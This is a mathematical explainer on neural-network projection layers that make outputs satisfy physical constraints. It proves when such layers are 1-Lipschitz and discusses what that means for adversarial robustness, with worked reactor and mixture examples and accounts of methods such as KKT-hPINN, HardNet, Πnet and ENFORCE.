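# Lipschitz-Continuous Projection Layers: Output Constraints and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks

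## What are output constraints, adversarial perturbations and Lipschitz constants?

A projection layer is a final step in a neural network that moves the network's prediction to the nearest point satisfying a known rule, such as the conservation of mass. Engineers add one so that a model of a chemical reactor or a road network cannot return a physically impossible answer. For many common rules, this step never moves two predictions further apart, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. Some provable defences against deliberate tampering with a network's inputs also rely on Lipschitz bounds, but it is not obvious that a projection layer's 1-Lipschitz property has much to do with those defences.

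A neural network is a function made of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on known examples.

### Rules that an output must obey

Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, trained a small network to stand in for a simulation of a reactor. The reactor combines benzene and ethylene, one molecule of each, into ethylbenzene. The network receives the temperature and the two feed rates. It predicts three outflows: ethylbenzene (y₁), unreacted benzene (y₂) and unreacted ethylene (y₃). Whatever the temperature, the chemistry fixes two relations:

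y₁ + y₂ = benzene fed

y₂ − y₃ = benzene fed − ethylene fed

Suppose 10 units of benzene and 8 of ethylene flow into a reactor. An outflow of (6, 4, 2) is possible. A prediction of (6.1, 4.2, 1.9) is numerically close, but it accounts for 10.3 units of benzene when only 10 went in. The discrepancy might not matter in a single reactor, but Chen and colleagues worry about whole plants, in which one network's output becomes the next network's input and such errors can grow.

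Both relations have the form By = b, where B is a fixed matrix and b depends on the feed. Such a constraint is called affine because it is linear in the output y apart from a constant. The outputs that satisfy every required relation make up the constraint set, which in the reactor is a straight line in three-dimensional space. Conservation laws are often affine, and *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) gives total mass balances as the standard case in chemical engineering. Some rules are inequalities. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) combines conservation of traffic flow with capacity limits, and limits of that kind define a region with flat sides. Such a region is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

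The older way to make a network's prediction ŷ satisfy a rule Bŷ = b is to add a penalty λ‖Bŷ − b‖² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is called a soft constraint. Training trades accuracy against violation of the rule, and nothing forces the violation to zero, especially on inputs outside the training data. A hard constraint is built into the architecture, so every output satisfies the rule whatever the network's weights are.

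Projection is one way to build a hard constraint. In the vocabulary of *Pinet* (2025), a trainable backbone f produces a raw output ŷ, and a projection layer replaces it with the closest point of the constraint set C:

P(ŷ) = the point y in C that minimises ‖y − ŷ‖

For the raw output (6.1, 4.2, 1.9), that point is (6, 4, 2). The distance between them, about 0.24, is the projection displacement. The projection step normally runs both during and after training, so the loss measures the error of the corrected output.

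Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on scaled data. In the reactor, the plain network violated the relations by about 10⁻¹, the network with a penalty by about 10⁻⁴, and the network with a projection layer by about 10⁻⁷, roughly the rounding error of the arithmetic. In a second test, on a plant with a single mass balance, the plain and penalised networks both violated the balance by about 10⁻³, while the network with projection again reached 10⁻⁷. The penalised network also had about four times the prediction error of the plain one, which suggests a poorly chosen λ. A better choice might well have narrowed the gap, but it would not have guaranteed that the outputs satisfy the constraints.

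*ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a curved constraint, which its method handles by projecting repeatedly onto flat approximations. The penalty cut the worst violation from 17.13% to 7.77% but barely changed the average (1.47% without it, 1.55% with it). Repeated projection brought both to zero within a small tolerance.

Projection does not guarantee a correct output. If the reactor's true outflow had been (7, 3, 1), which also satisfies both relations, the projection layer would still have returned (6, 4, 2), because it finds the permitted answer nearest to its input without using the true outflow.

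### Small changes chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the output as harmfully as possible. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace its systematic study to two independent groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy. Szegedy's group showed that a change no person would notice could alter an image classifier's answer. As a partial explanation, they bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large.

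An attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the output f(x + δ) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Brau and colleagues stress that such perturbations are easy to compute but rarely arise from ordinary noise, so a network can pass every routine test and still be fragile. They also point out that the mathematics does not require intent, since an "attack" is the smallest disturbance that breaks the system.

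Networks that predict physical quantities have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger. Altering fewer than 1% of the inputs, within physically reasonable limits, increased the prediction error many times over. Random alterations of the same size almost never did. The altered predictions could still look physically plausible so, as with (6, 4, 2), an answer can be permissible but badly wrong.

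What counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a vector's length. Two norms dominate the subject, both members of the ℓp family that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out formally:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. For the perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4), they are 0.5 and 0.4. The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and shifting every one of them by 0.01 produces an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. In n dimensions the ℓ2 norm can be up to √n times the ℓ∞ norm, so a guarantee stated in one norm may be very weak in the other.

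Physical prediction adds a complication that image classification mostly lacks. A slightly altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, and the right label stays put. But if the benzene feed really rises by one unit, then y₁ + y₂ must rise by one unit too, and a network that ignored the change would be wrong. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, make this point about differential equations, where a new input generally means a new exact solution. Their aim is accordingly to match the sensitivity of the true system, which may be high, and they do not try to drive the network's sensitivity as low as it will go. For such a model, robustness means freedom from excess sensitivity. (A corrupted sensor is a different matter. There the reactor has not changed, and any movement in the prediction is error.)

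### How far a network can stretch a distance

A Lipschitz constant turns sensitivity into a single number. A map f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, written Lip(f). If Lip(f) = 3, an input change of size 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The inequality covers every perturbation of that size, including the ones nobody has thought to try, and no finite set of tests can offer as much. A map with a constant of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz, or nonexpansive.

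For a smooth function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J replaces the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. Close to a point x, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + Jδ. The largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, in the ℓ2 norm, is its largest singular value. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use a classical theorem to express Lip(f) as the supremum, over all inputs where the derivative exists, of the Jacobian's largest singular value.

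The Jacobian of a linear layer Wx + b is W everywhere, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) explain in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the ℓ∞ constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of its matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a constant of √2, about 1.41, in the ℓ2 norm and 2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

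Constants multiply when maps follow one another. If g acts on the output of f, then

Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f)

The map f stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of Lip(f), and g then stretches that distance by at most a factor of Lip(g), so the composition g∘f has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lip(g) Lip(f). This rule makes the subject tractable because it bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network using the constants of its layers.

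Multiplying the layers' constants gives only an upper bound, which can be loose. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5 and applies ReLU, and its second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. The layers have constants 3 and 2, so the bound is 6. But the first coordinate passes through factors of 3 and 0.5, which multiply to 1.5, and the second through 0.5 and 2, which multiply to 1. The true constant is therefore 1.5, well below the bound, because the two layers stretch different coordinates and no input change is stretched by both.

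Real networks have the same misalignment on a larger scale. Scaman and Virmaux show that in an idealised case, where each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random, the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant by roughly a factor of π for each activation layer. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the overestimate is a factor of about 100. They also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

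Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give an extreme example of a bound that is valid but practically uninformative. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, while limiting the size of its weight matrices. The version that matched an ordinary model's accuracy had a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, yet its largest internal value on a large batch of text was 160.

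A smaller Lipschitz bound can indicate a more robust network. The same researchers compared two image classifiers, each about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack, as expected from theory. However, the two were trained with different optimisation methods, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

### Two things called projection

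So far, "projection" has meant correcting a network's output, but in the literature on Lipschitz networks it often means correcting the weights.

Gouk and colleagues use the weight version. They choose a limit λ (unrelated to the penalty price above) and, after each training step, check the norm of every weight matrix. Any matrix over the limit gets replaced by

W / max(1, ‖W‖ / λ)

which leaves a compliant matrix alone and shrinks an oversized one. With λ = 1, the first layer of the example above would have its factors of 3 and 0.5 divided by 3, giving 1 and about 0.17. A network of d such layers then has a constant of at most λᵈ. Brau and colleagues describe relatives of this method that push weight matrices towards the orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 length exactly.

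Output projection adjusts each prediction, during and after training, to guarantee that it obeys the balance equation. It doesn't limit the backbone's weights, so the backbone can still react strongly to changes in its inputs. Weight projection adjusts the weight matrices during training to limit how strongly the network can react, but the network can still violate the balance equation, for example by predicting 10.3 units of benzene from 10. Attack algorithms, including the one Huang and colleagues use, rely on a third kind of projection that moves the perturbation back inside its budget after each step of the search. From here on, "projection layer" always refers to outputs.

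Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove that projection onto an affine constraint set is 1-Lipschitz, and they present this as a source of stability in training. They do not extend the claim to curved constraints in general. Put their result into the composition rule, for a constraint set that stays fixed as the input varies, and it gives

Lip(P∘f) ≤ Lip(P) · Lip(f) ≤ Lip(f)

So the projection layer cannot raise the bound, but the inequality does not guarantee that the layer lowers it. A backbone with a bound of 7,618.8 still has that bound with the layer attached. In the reactor, the constraint set also changes with the feed rates, because they appear in b. How much does a last layer that cannot stretch distances protect a network against a deliberately chosen change to its input?

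## Why is projection onto a flat or convex set 1-Lipschitz?

The inequality Lip(P∘f) ≤ Lip(f) depends on the projection layer P never moving two raw outputs further apart. For an affine constraint set, P has an explicit formula, and a few lines of linear algebra prove this property. Convex sets in general have no such formula, so the proof uses the angle at the nearest point. Both proofs measure distance in the ℓ2 norm, and the conclusion can fail in other norms.

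### Flat sets

Take a constraint By = b, with m independent equations on d outputs. The shortest route from a raw output ŷ to the set meets it at a right angle, since any sideways movement would add length without bringing ŷ closer. The rows of B span the directions perpendicular to the set. The nearest point is therefore ŷ − Bᵀλ for some list of m coefficients λ. Requiring B(ŷ − Bᵀλ) = b gives λ = (BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b), and so

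P(ŷ) = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b) = Πŷ + Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹b

Π = I − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B

where I is the identity matrix. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. If some of the equations repeat others, BBᵀ has no inverse, but *Stochastic Reformulations of Linear Systems* (2017) shows that the formula still works with a pseudoinverse in its place.

The term Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹b is the same for every raw output, so it cancels when one projected output is subtracted from another. For two raw outputs u and v,

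P(u) − P(v) = Π(u − v)

The matrix Π is symmetric. It is also idempotent, meaning that Π² = Π, because projecting a second time changes nothing. Suppose Πe = μe for some nonzero vector e. Applying Π again gives μ²e = μe, so the eigenvalue μ must be 0 or 1. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the change u − v splits into perpendicular pieces, each of which Π either keeps whole or deletes. By Pythagoras,

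‖u − v‖² = ‖Π(u − v)‖² + ‖(I − Π)(u − v)‖² ≥ ‖P(u) − P(v)‖²

which is the 1-Lipschitz property.

Suppose two outputs are the shares of a mixture and must satisfy y₁ + y₂ = 1. Then Π has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and the layer takes half of any excess from each output. The raw output (0.8, 0.6) has an excess of 0.4 and goes to (0.6, 0.4). The raw output (0.9, 0.6) has an excess of 0.5 and goes to (0.65, 0.35). The raw outputs are 0.1 apart and the projected ones about 0.071 apart. Other changes to (0.8, 0.6) shrink by different amounts:

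| Change in raw output | Length | Change in projected output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.100 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.071 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 |

Projection onto the line y₁ + y₂ = 1 preserves any change along the line and removes any change perpendicular to it, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. No smaller constant is valid for any flat or convex set with at least two points, because points in the set are their own projections and the layer leaves the distance between them unchanged. If the set has a single point, the layer's output is the same whatever the backbone produces, and the constant is 0.

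In the reactor, with the feeds held fixed, the projection preserves only the part of a change that lies along (1, −1, −1), because each extra unit of ethylbenzene uses up one unit of benzene and one of ethylene. The raw output (6.1, 4.2, 1.9) differs from (6, 4, 2) by (0.1, 0.2, −0.1), which is perpendicular to that direction, so the layer removes the whole difference. But if the backbone's output moves from (6, 4, 2) to (7, 3, 1), the layer passes the entire change through, because both outputs balance.

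With d outputs and m equations, Π keeps a fraction (d − m)/d of a change's squared length, averaged over all directions. The reactor has three outputs and two equations, so the fraction is one third. For a single mass balance over 50 outputs it is 98%, so the layer shortens a typical change by only about 1%.

### Convex sets

With inequalities such as y ≥ 0, no single matrix Π describes the projection, because the constraints that affect it depend on the raw output. The proof uses the inner product ⟨r, s⟩ = r₁s₁ + … + r_d s_d, which is zero when two vectors are perpendicular and negative when the angle between them exceeds 90°. The proof also requires the constraint set C to be closed (it includes its boundary), so that every raw output has exactly one nearest point in C. Yudong Chen (2024) proves this uniqueness in *Lecture 14*, from a university course on optimisation.

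Let p = P(u) be the nearest point to u, and let y be any other point of C. Because C is convex, it contains the whole segment from p to y. So p + t(y − p) belongs to C for every t between 0 and 1, and it cannot be closer to u than p is:

‖u − p‖² ≤ ‖u − p − t(y − p)‖² = ‖u − p‖² − 2t⟨u − p, y − p⟩ + t²‖y − p‖²

Cancelling ‖u − p‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves

⟨u − p, y − p⟩ ≤ 0

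The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that the angle between the two vectors is "greater than or equal to 90°". If the angle were smaller, a short step from p towards y would get closer to u, so p would not be the nearest point.

Now take a second raw output v, with nearest point q = P(v). Using the inequality once at p, with q as the other point, and once at q, with p as the other point, gives

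⟨u − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0

Adding the two and rearranging,

‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the right-hand side is at most ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖. Dividing by ‖p − q‖ gives ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖. We can also see this geometrically by imagining two parallel walls through p and q, both at right angles to the segment between them. The angle condition puts u on or behind the wall at p, and v on or behind the wall at q, so u and v are at least as far apart as the walls, which are ‖p − q‖ apart.

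Narang and Sangeeta (2009), in *A Note on The Convexity of Chebyshev Sets*, cite a 1957 paper by R. R. Phelps for the theorem. They also credit Phelps with a converse: if every point has a unique nearest point in C, and the map to that point is nonexpansive, then C must be convex. To see why, suppose r and s belong to C but their midpoint does not. The midpoint is the only point within ‖r − s‖/2 of both r and s. Its projection is a different point, so it is further than that from r or s. Since r and s project to themselves, the map has increased a distance and is not nonexpansive.

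A familiar example of a convex projection is the one onto the set y ≥ 0. Chen's notes show that it replaces each negative coordinate with zero, which is exactly what ReLU does, so ReLU's Lipschitz constant of 1 is a special case of the theorem. The example also shows how the surviving directions vary from place to place:

- At (0.3, 0.2), inside the set, every small change survives.
- At (0.3, −0.2), which projects to (0.3, 0), a small change in the first coordinate survives and one in the second disappears.
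- At (−0.1, −0.2), which projects to the corner (0, 0), every small change disappears.

If the boundary is rounded, the projection can also shrink a change without removing it. Suppose C is a disc of radius 1 and the raw output lies at distance 2 from its centre. The layer halves a small sideways change and removes a small change directly towards or away from the centre.

### A stronger property than 1-Lipschitz

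The proof passed through the inequality ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨u − v, p − q⟩, which is stronger than the final result. Maps that satisfy it are called firmly nonexpansive. Bruck, in a paper from the 1970s, credits this inequality for nearest-point maps to Browder. Expanding ‖(u − v) − (p − q)‖² turns it into an equivalent form:

‖p − q‖² + ‖(u − p) − (v − q)‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖²

The first term is the squared change in the projected output, and the second is the squared change in the correction that the layer applies. Their sum is at most the squared change in the input, so for a given change in the input, the more the correction changes, the less the output can change. On a flat set, the inequality becomes the Pythagorean equality from the affine proof.

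Not every 1-Lipschitz map is firmly nonexpansive. The map x ↦ −x preserves all distances, but it makes the inner product ⟨u − v, p − q⟩ negative, so the inequality fails. *Nonconvex notions of regularity and convergence of fundamental algorithms for feasibility problems* (2012) gives another equivalent condition for firm nonexpansiveness, that the reflection 2P − I is nonexpansive. P is then the average of the identity and a nonexpansive map. The difference matters for algorithms that apply a map repeatedly, because the iterates of a firmly nonexpansive map converge to a fixed point if it has one, while those of x ↦ −x alternate between x and −x.

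Firm nonexpansiveness also has a consequence for accuracy. Let v be the true output and suppose that it obeys the rule, so that P(v) = v. The inequality becomes

‖P(u) − v‖² + ‖u − P(u)‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖²

Projection therefore reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the output. Suppose the reactor's true outflow is (7, 3, 1) and the raw output is (6.1, 4.2, 1.9). Projection moves the output by a squared distance of 0.06, and the squared error falls from 3.06 to 3.00. The guaranteed improvement is small here because nearly all of the error lies in directions that the projection leaves unchanged.

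### What changes when distance is measured differently

The convex proof uses only general properties of inner products, so it works for inner products other than the ordinary one. A symmetric matrix W with positive eigenvalues defines a weighted norm,

‖r‖_W = √(rᵀWr)

and a weighted projection that picks the point of C nearest in that norm. *Asymptotics of constrained M-estimation under convexity* (2025) proves that this projection is nonexpansive in the W-norm. *Extended MF-FBSDEs with nonlinear domination-monotonicity conditions and stochastic optimal controls* (2026) states the firm inequality for any inner product on ℝⁿ.

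Weights let a designer decide which outputs the layer should correct most. A large weight on an output penalizes changes to it heavily, so the layer adjusts the others instead. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted projection in networks that predict a whole probability distribution, and the weighting matrix W can itself be learned. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann include W in their general definition but normally set it to the identity. A network that rescales its outputs before an ordinary projection and converts them back afterwards also implicitly performs a weighted projection in the original units.

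For an affine set the weighted projection is

P_W(ŷ) = ŷ − W⁻¹Bᵀ(BW⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b)

and in the ordinary ℓ2 norm it can stretch distances. Suppose the rule is y₂ = 10y₁, with a weight of 100 on y₁ and 1 on y₂. A change of (0.1, 0) in the raw output produces a change of (0.05, 0.5) in the projected output. The ℓ2 length has grown from 0.1 to about 0.50. The W-norm has shrunk from 1 to about 0.71, as the theorem requires.

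For any convex set, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the W-weighted projection is at most √κ, where κ is the ratio of W's largest eigenvalue to its smallest (its condition number). This is because converting from the ℓ2 norm to the W-norm and back introduces a factor of at most √κ. An affine projection cannot reach this bound unless κ = 1, because it would have to turn a change along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue into a change along the one with the smallest. These eigenvectors are also perpendicular under the W-weighted inner product, so a weighted projection onto the second maps any change along the first to zero.

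Two results together give the exact limit. Antezana, Corach and colleagues, in *Weighted projections and Riesz frames*, quote a formula for the ℓ2 constant of any linear projection, 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the smallest angle between the directions it keeps and the directions it deletes. For a weighted projection, these directions are perpendicular in the W-norm. Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, show that c can then be at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and that some pairs of directions attain this value. Substituting it gives

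largest ℓ2 constant = (√κ + 1/√κ) / 2

which is close to half of √κ when κ is large. With κ = 100 the limit is 5.05, and the rule y₂ = 10y₁ attains it, for a raw change in the direction (10, 1).

This limit allows for the worst constraint set, and the constant for a particular set may be much smaller. Antezana and colleagues describe a theorem of G. W. Stewart that, for a fixed flat set, the ℓ2 constant stays bounded over all diagonal weightings, however large κ becomes. For y₁ + y₂ = 1, the constant never exceeds √2. For y₂ = 10y₁, it approaches √101, about 10.05, as the weight on y₁ grows without limit. At that extreme, the layer keeps y₁ unchanged and sets y₂ to 10y₁, so an error in y₁ produces an error ten times larger in y₂.

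The unweighted projection has a similar problem in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose four outputs must have a fixed sum, and the raw errors are (1, −1, −1, −1). These add up to −2, so the layer adds 0.5 to each output and the errors become (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The ℓ2 error falls from 2 to about 1.73, but the largest single error rises by half. If each output has its own error tolerance, a prediction that was within tolerance could exceed it after projection.

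The symmetry and idempotence of Π limit its ℓ∞ constant, the largest row sum of absolute values. Let p now stand for the diagonal entry in some row of Π. Because Π² = Π, the squares of the entries in that row add up to p, so the squares of the d − 1 entries off the diagonal add up to p − p². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute values of those entries sum to at most √((d − 1)p(1 − p)), so

row sum ≤ p + √((d − 1)p(1 − p))

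Writing p as (1 + cos θ)/2 turns the right-hand side into ½(1 + cos θ + √(d − 1) sin θ), whose maximum over θ is

(1 + √d) / 2

For d = 4 this is 1.5, the factor in the fixed-sum example. For fixed sums over more outputs, the constant is smaller than the formula gives, because it is 2 − 2/d, which stays below 2. A constraint reaches the formula's limit when one output has a much larger coefficient than the rest. With 100 outputs, one with a coefficient of 9 and 99 with a coefficient of 1, projection turns a raw change of 1 in the first output and −1 in each of the others into a change of 5.5 in the first.

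The projection cannot stretch every output that much at once. *Upper bound on the k-th eigenvalue of a graph* (2026) quotes a bound on the sum of the absolute values of a projection matrix's entries. For a single equation on d outputs, the bound is 2(d − 1), so the absolute values in each row sum to at most 2 − 2/d on average.

Choosing the nearest point in the ℓ∞ norm would not restore the guarantee. The nearest point may not be unique. For the rule y₁ = 1, every point from (1, −1) to (1, 1) is nearest to the origin, at ℓ∞ distance 1. Uniqueness would not be enough either. Bërdëllima and Steidl (2021), in *On α-Firmly Nonexpansive Operators in r-Uniformly Convex Spaces*, recall another theorem of Phelps, that in three or more dimensions nearest-point maps are nonexpansive for all closed convex sets only if the norm comes from an inner product.

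For a single equation, a designer concerned with the ℓ∞ norm can use a linear correction other than the nearest-point projection. *Hyperplanes of finite-dimensional normed spaces with the maximal relative projection constant* (2014) relies on the fact that, in any norm, some linear projection onto such a flat set has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 − 2/d. For 100 outputs, this bound is 1.98, compared with a constant of 5.5 for the Euclidean projection in the example. Simply leaving the heavy output unchanged and spreading the correction evenly over the other 99 gives a constant of about 2.07.

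## How does a network carry out the projection?

For an affine constraint, a network can apply the formula P(ŷ) = ŷ − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bŷ − b) as one more layer. Inequalities and curved constraints usually have no such formula. For these, a designer can use a different correction that has one, or approach the constraint set in repeated steps. The choice affects how closely the output satisfies the constraint and whether the layer is still the nearest-point map that the 1-Lipschitz proof covers.

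### One formula for affine constraints

Chen and colleagues call their reactor network's design KKT-hPINN, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that the solution of a constrained minimisation problem must satisfy. Their constraints are linear in the network's input x as well as its output, Ax + By = b. Moving Ax to the right-hand side and applying the formula gives

P(ŷ) = Πŷ + Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(b − Ax)

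None of these matrices depends on the input, so a program can compute them once, before training starts. The layer then amounts to two multiplications by fixed matrices, and its output satisfies the constraint exactly, apart from rounding error.

The dependence on x can also be nonlinear. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) use the example y₁ + ½y₂ = 3x₁² + 2x₂³. For any given input, the right-hand side is a number. If the raw output makes the left-hand side exceed that number by r, the layer subtracts 0.8r from y₁ and 0.4r from y₂. On validation data, the network with this layer had a mean squared error of 7.9, compared with 12.5 for a plain network and 100.4 for one with a penalty. The average violation was 2.51 for the plain network, 2.55 with the penalty, and below 10⁻⁶ with projection.

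If the matrix B changes with the input, the formula still holds, but the program has to invert BBᵀ for every input. With m constraints, each inversion takes on the order of m³ operations.

### A formula for inequalities

*HardNet* (2024) handles rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A and the bounds may depend on the input. Finding the nearest permitted point has no general formula once there is more than one inequality. HardNet uses another correction instead:

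y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ r(ŷ)

Each entry of r measures how far one constrained quantity lies outside its bounds. It is positive above the upper bound, negative below the lower one and zero in between. Multiplying both sides by A gives Ay = Aŷ − r(ŷ), so quantities outside their bounds move to the bound they violated, and those within them keep their values. The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there cannot be more constraints than outputs.

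HardNet's output always satisfies the constraints, but it may not be the nearest point that does. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, and the raw output is (1, −2). The nearest permitted point is (0, −2), which is 1 away. HardNet keeps y₁ + y₂ at −1 and returns (0, −1), which is 1.41 away. Near this raw output, the layer maps (y₁, y₂) to (0, y₁ + y₂), so changing the raw output by (0.1, 0.1) changes the result by (0, 0.2). The length of the change grows from 0.141 to 0.2, so HardNet's layer is not 1-Lipschitz in general, even though the constraint set is convex.

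*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) restates a theorem from the HardNet paper about what a network can learn with a built-in constraint. If the backbones can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired, then with the layer added they can still approximate every continuous function that obeys the constraints. For nearest-point projection onto a convex set, this holds because the layer never moves an output further from a permitted target.

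### Splitting a convex set in two

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, compute the true nearest point for a wide range of convex sets. They use the fact that a complicated set is often the overlap of two simple ones. Suppose y must satisfy Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u. They introduce auxiliary variables a = Cy and treat y and a as one longer vector. The first simple set contains the vectors with Ey = q and a = Cy, and because it is affine, the usual formula projects onto it. The second requires only l ≤ a ≤ u, and projecting onto it means clipping each entry of a to its bounds.

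Projecting onto the two sets in turn would lead to a permitted point, but not necessarily the one nearest to ŷ. Πnet therefore uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which carries a running vector s from step to step. When the rule needs no auxiliary variables, and with convenient values for the algorithm's two tuning parameters, one step is:

1. Project s onto the affine set to get z.
2. Clip (2z − s + ŷ)/2 to the bounds to get t.
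3. Replace s by s + t − z.

Suppose two shares of a mixture must add up to 1 and cannot be negative, and the raw output is (1.5, −0.1). The nearest permitted point is (1, 0). Starting from s = ŷ, the successive values of z are:

| Step | z | Sum | Distance below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.3, −0.3) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (1.15, −0.15) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | (1.075, −0.075) | 1 | 0.075 |
| 4 | (1.0375, −0.0375) | 1 | 0.0375 |

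Every z has the right sum because it comes directly from an affine projection, but the second share reaches zero only in the limit. Πnet in general also returns z, so its output satisfies the equations after any number of steps, but satisfies the inequalities only to within a tolerance that shrinks with more steps. For sets with flat sides, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, as it does here. For other convex sets, it may shrink only in proportion to 1/k after k steps.

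Training also needs the derivative of the layer's output with respect to ŷ. The obvious method is to store every step and differentiate through all of them, which uses more memory the longer the algorithm runs. Πnet avoids this by differentiating the end point directly. Write Φ for one full step. At the limit s*, another step changes nothing, so s* = Φ(s*, ŷ). Differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) · ds*/dŷ = ∂Φ/∂ŷ

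This is a linear system that involves only the final point, however many steps led to it. Πnet solves it approximately, with at most 25 iterations by default. Grontas and colleagues compared the results with derivatives estimated from small changes to ŷ, and the discrepancy fell rapidly as they allowed more iterations. They also use the 1-Lipschitz property, because by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz map is differentiable almost everywhere.

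The number of steps depends heavily on how the constraints are scaled. Πnet first rescales the variables but measures distance to ŷ in the original units, so the layer still computes an unweighted projection. On a problem with 1,000 variables, automatic tuning set the number of steps to 350 without rescaling and 50 with it.

### Following a curved constraint

Suppose the rule is c(x, y) = 0, where c is a nonlinear function of the output. ENFORCE handles such rules with a module called AdaNP, short for adaptive-depth neural projection. At the current output y, the module computes J, the Jacobian of c with respect to y, and replaces the curved constraint by its linear approximation, c(x, y) + J(y′ − y) = 0. The solutions y′ form a flat set, and the nearest one is

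y′ = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ c(x, y)

AdaNP then repeats the calculation at y′. It stops when the residual c is below a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. If the constraint is affine in y, the approximation is exact, so one step is enough.

For example, if the rule is y₂ = y₁², then c = y₂ − y₁² and J = (−2y₁, 1). The projection starts from the raw output (1, 1.2), which nearly satisfies the rule.

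- **Step 1.** The residual is 0.2, J is (−2, 1) and JJᵀ is 5. The module subtracts (0.2/5) · (−2, 1) = (−0.08, 0.04), which gives (1.08, 1.16).
- **Step 2.** The residual is now 1.16 − 1.1664 = −0.0064, J is (−2.16, 1) and JJᵀ is 5.6656. The same calculation gives (1.07756, 1.16113), where the residual is about −0.000006.

For this rule, the residual after each step is minus the square of the change in y₁, so small steps leave tiny residuals. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann prove a weaker result for the general case. Suppose c is twice continuously differentiable and the rows of J are linearly independent at some permitted point. If the raw output is close enough to that point, the residual tends to zero at a linear rate, meaning that it eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They give no guarantee for raw outputs far from such a point.

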